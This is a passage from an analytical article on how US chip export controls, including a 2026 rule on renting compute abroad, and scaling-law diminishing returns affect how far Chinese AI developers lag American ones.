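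Developers can also prepare for particular tests. The Interconnects newsletter article *GLM-5.3* says that many AI companies, not only Chinese ones, buy training data for the benchmarks on which they trail. The article accepts GLM-5.3's published scores as genuine but says the model is probably narrower than the best American ones.

Differences unrelated to chips could also lengthen the lag. At the end of 2025, DeepSeek had about a twentieth as many employees as Anthropic. Zilan Qian of the research organisation GovAI writes in ChinaTalk that salaries at Chinese AI companies are roughly an eighth of those at leading American ones. China's industry for specialised training data is also less developed than America's.

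But some of these differences may result from the chip shortage. Qian argues that researchers are less keen to work where they cannot freely test new ideas. If so, a comparison that held staff constant would miss part of the effect of compute. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, which helps it run less efficient chips, but Qian sees the supply of advanced chips and memory as the real limit.

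### The rule on renting chips abroad

A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in data centers outside China. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from using remote computing to get around limits on chip exports. Exporters now need a licence to supply a data center that they know will provide more than a set amount of computing to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries.

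The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", the government's measure of chip capability, or roughly 750 H100s according to The Business Times. Linked data centers count together. At 40% of their top speed, 750 H100s would perform about 2.3e24 FLOP in 90 days, around two-thirds of the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3. The threshold therefore allows a training run that is fairly large by 2024 standards, but not one of 1e26 FLOP.

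Data centers that already served such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) gives the deadline as 17 February 2027 and says BIS will decide case by case.

Several developers expect delays. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told analysts that training of its Hunyuan models would slow and updates would come later. Moonshot rents most of its training compute abroad. According to an unnamed source, it expects the time between major releases to grow from the usual six months to a year or more if it loses that access entirely. In that case, its next flagship, Kimi K4, might arrive around mid-2027.

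Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November. One source blamed the delay partly on better safeguards against distillation, and said the new rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Z.ai had already missed its schedule a week after the rule took effect, so the original delay is better evidence about distillation than about chips. Z.ai has since released GLM-5.4, a 750-billion-parameter model that the company says can match models three or four times its size because of a new design.

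The conversion predicts a six-month delay for a developer whose compute falls by a factor of 2 to 3.5. That is plausible for Moonshot, but the effect on China as a whole should be smaller. If China lost the quarter of its compute that comes from remote access, the conversion predicts that its lag would grow by about 1.4 months if methods improve threefold a year, or 2.4 months if they don't improve. Epoch's measured lag has varied by ten months since 2023, so an effect of that size would be hard to detect.

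Comparing developers would be a better test of the rule. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are thought to have large stockpiles of Nvidia chips, while Moonshot depends on rented ones. If the rule matters, Moonshot should fall further behind after February 2027 than companies with stockpiles, especially in models that need a new pretraining run. If K4 arrives on time and near the frontier without new access to chips, that would be evidence that the rule had little effect.

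Researchers would have to choose the benchmarks in advance and account for each company's reliance on distillation. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that safeguards against distillation will have an effect sooner than limits on compute, because the safeguards slow the later training that goes into intermediate releases, while the limits will mostly hurt the large pretraining runs for flagship models.

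This timing could help separate the two effects, but only partly. Qian cites an estimate by SemiAnalysis that training after pretraining will use 55% of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined compute by late 2026, compared with 7% for pretraining. A chip shortage would affect both stages for Chinese developers that follow the same approach. Stockpiles and Chinese chips could also delay or reduce the effect, so a small change in the first half of 2027 would not be conclusive.

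### Could a compute lead matter less over time?

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that diminishing returns will eventually make even enormous differences in compute unimportant. They compare a frontier developer, whose spending grows every year, with a "meek" developer that always spends $1,000 on training. Both start with 1e20 FLOP, and a scaling law gives the loss:

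L = 1.7 + 1070 × C^(−0.155)

Here C is effective compute. Better hardware multiplies it by 1.4 each year and better methods by 2.8, for both developers. The frontier developer also spends 3.57 times as much each year. The difference in loss after t years is therefore:

1070 × [(3.92^t × 1e20)^(−0.155) − (14^t × 1e20)^(−0.155)]

The table shows what this gives.

| Years | Frontier developer's compute advantage | Difference in loss |
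|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6 times | 0.12 |
| 3.3 | 70 times | 0.20 |
| 5 | 580 times | 0.18 |
| 10 | 340,000 times | 0.09 |
| 20 | 110 billion times | 0.01 |

The difference in loss peaks after about three years and then shrinks, although the difference in compute keeps growing. It shrinks because both developers are approaching the floor of 1.7 and have less loss left to remove. The last row is only an extrapolation of the formula, because the frontier run would cost about $110 trillion.

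In the same model, the frontier developer's lead in time grows even as the gap in loss shrinks. Effective compute grows 14-fold a year for the frontier developer and 3.92-fold for the meek one, so the meek developer needs about 1.93 times as long to reach any given loss. It reaches the frontier's five-year level 4.7 years late and its ten-year level 9.3 years late. China's lag has stayed fairly steady since 2023 instead of growing this way, because Chinese developers have not kept their spending fixed.

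Gundlach and colleagues found mixed evidence that smaller and cheaper models are catching up with the best ones. On MMLU-Pro, models priced at $0.50 to $1 per million tokens had come much closer to the best models available. But when the researchers compared models with similar numbers of parameters, a rough stand-in for training compute, the gap seemed to be constant or growing. There is therefore better evidence that good models are cheap to use than that they are cheap to train.

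The main reply, which the paper also discusses, is that a small difference in average loss can correspond to a large difference in ability. Very little text depends on arithmetic, for example, so a model that learns the rules of arithmetic improves its average loss only slightly. Small differences also compound across tokens, so a loss advantage of 0.01 per token makes a 1,000-token text about 22,000 times as probable. Even a slight advantage may also be enough to win a contest repeatedly.

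*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same research group, shows that the result depends on the measure of performance. If the measure has a maximum, such as 100% on a benchmark, both developers eventually approach it and the gap closes, but without a maximum the gap can persist. For example, if a score rises by 10 points with every tenfold increase in compute, a developer whose spending stays fixed falls another 5.5 points behind each year at the growth rates above.

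The gap between two models can therefore look small on one measure and large on another. Suppose one model gets 99% of the steps in a task right and a better one gets 99.9% right. Their success rates on single steps are nearly the same, but the better model makes a tenth as many mistakes, so it has an even chance of finishing 693 steps without one, compared with 69 steps for the other model. This difference matters much more to someone who wants to hand over a month of work than to someone who checks every step.

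For export controls, the relevant measure depends on what the government fears. If the danger begins once a model can reliably help with a particular attack, Fogelson and colleagues conclude that limits on compute only delay that point, as long as the restricted country's hardware and methods keep improving. If the outcome depends on having the stronger model, as it may when one side's AI defends against the other's, a lead can remain valuable even after both models pass any fixed test. The analysis assumes that everyone gets the improvements in methods. If leading developers keep their best methods secret, others will take longer to catch up, even on measures with a maximum.
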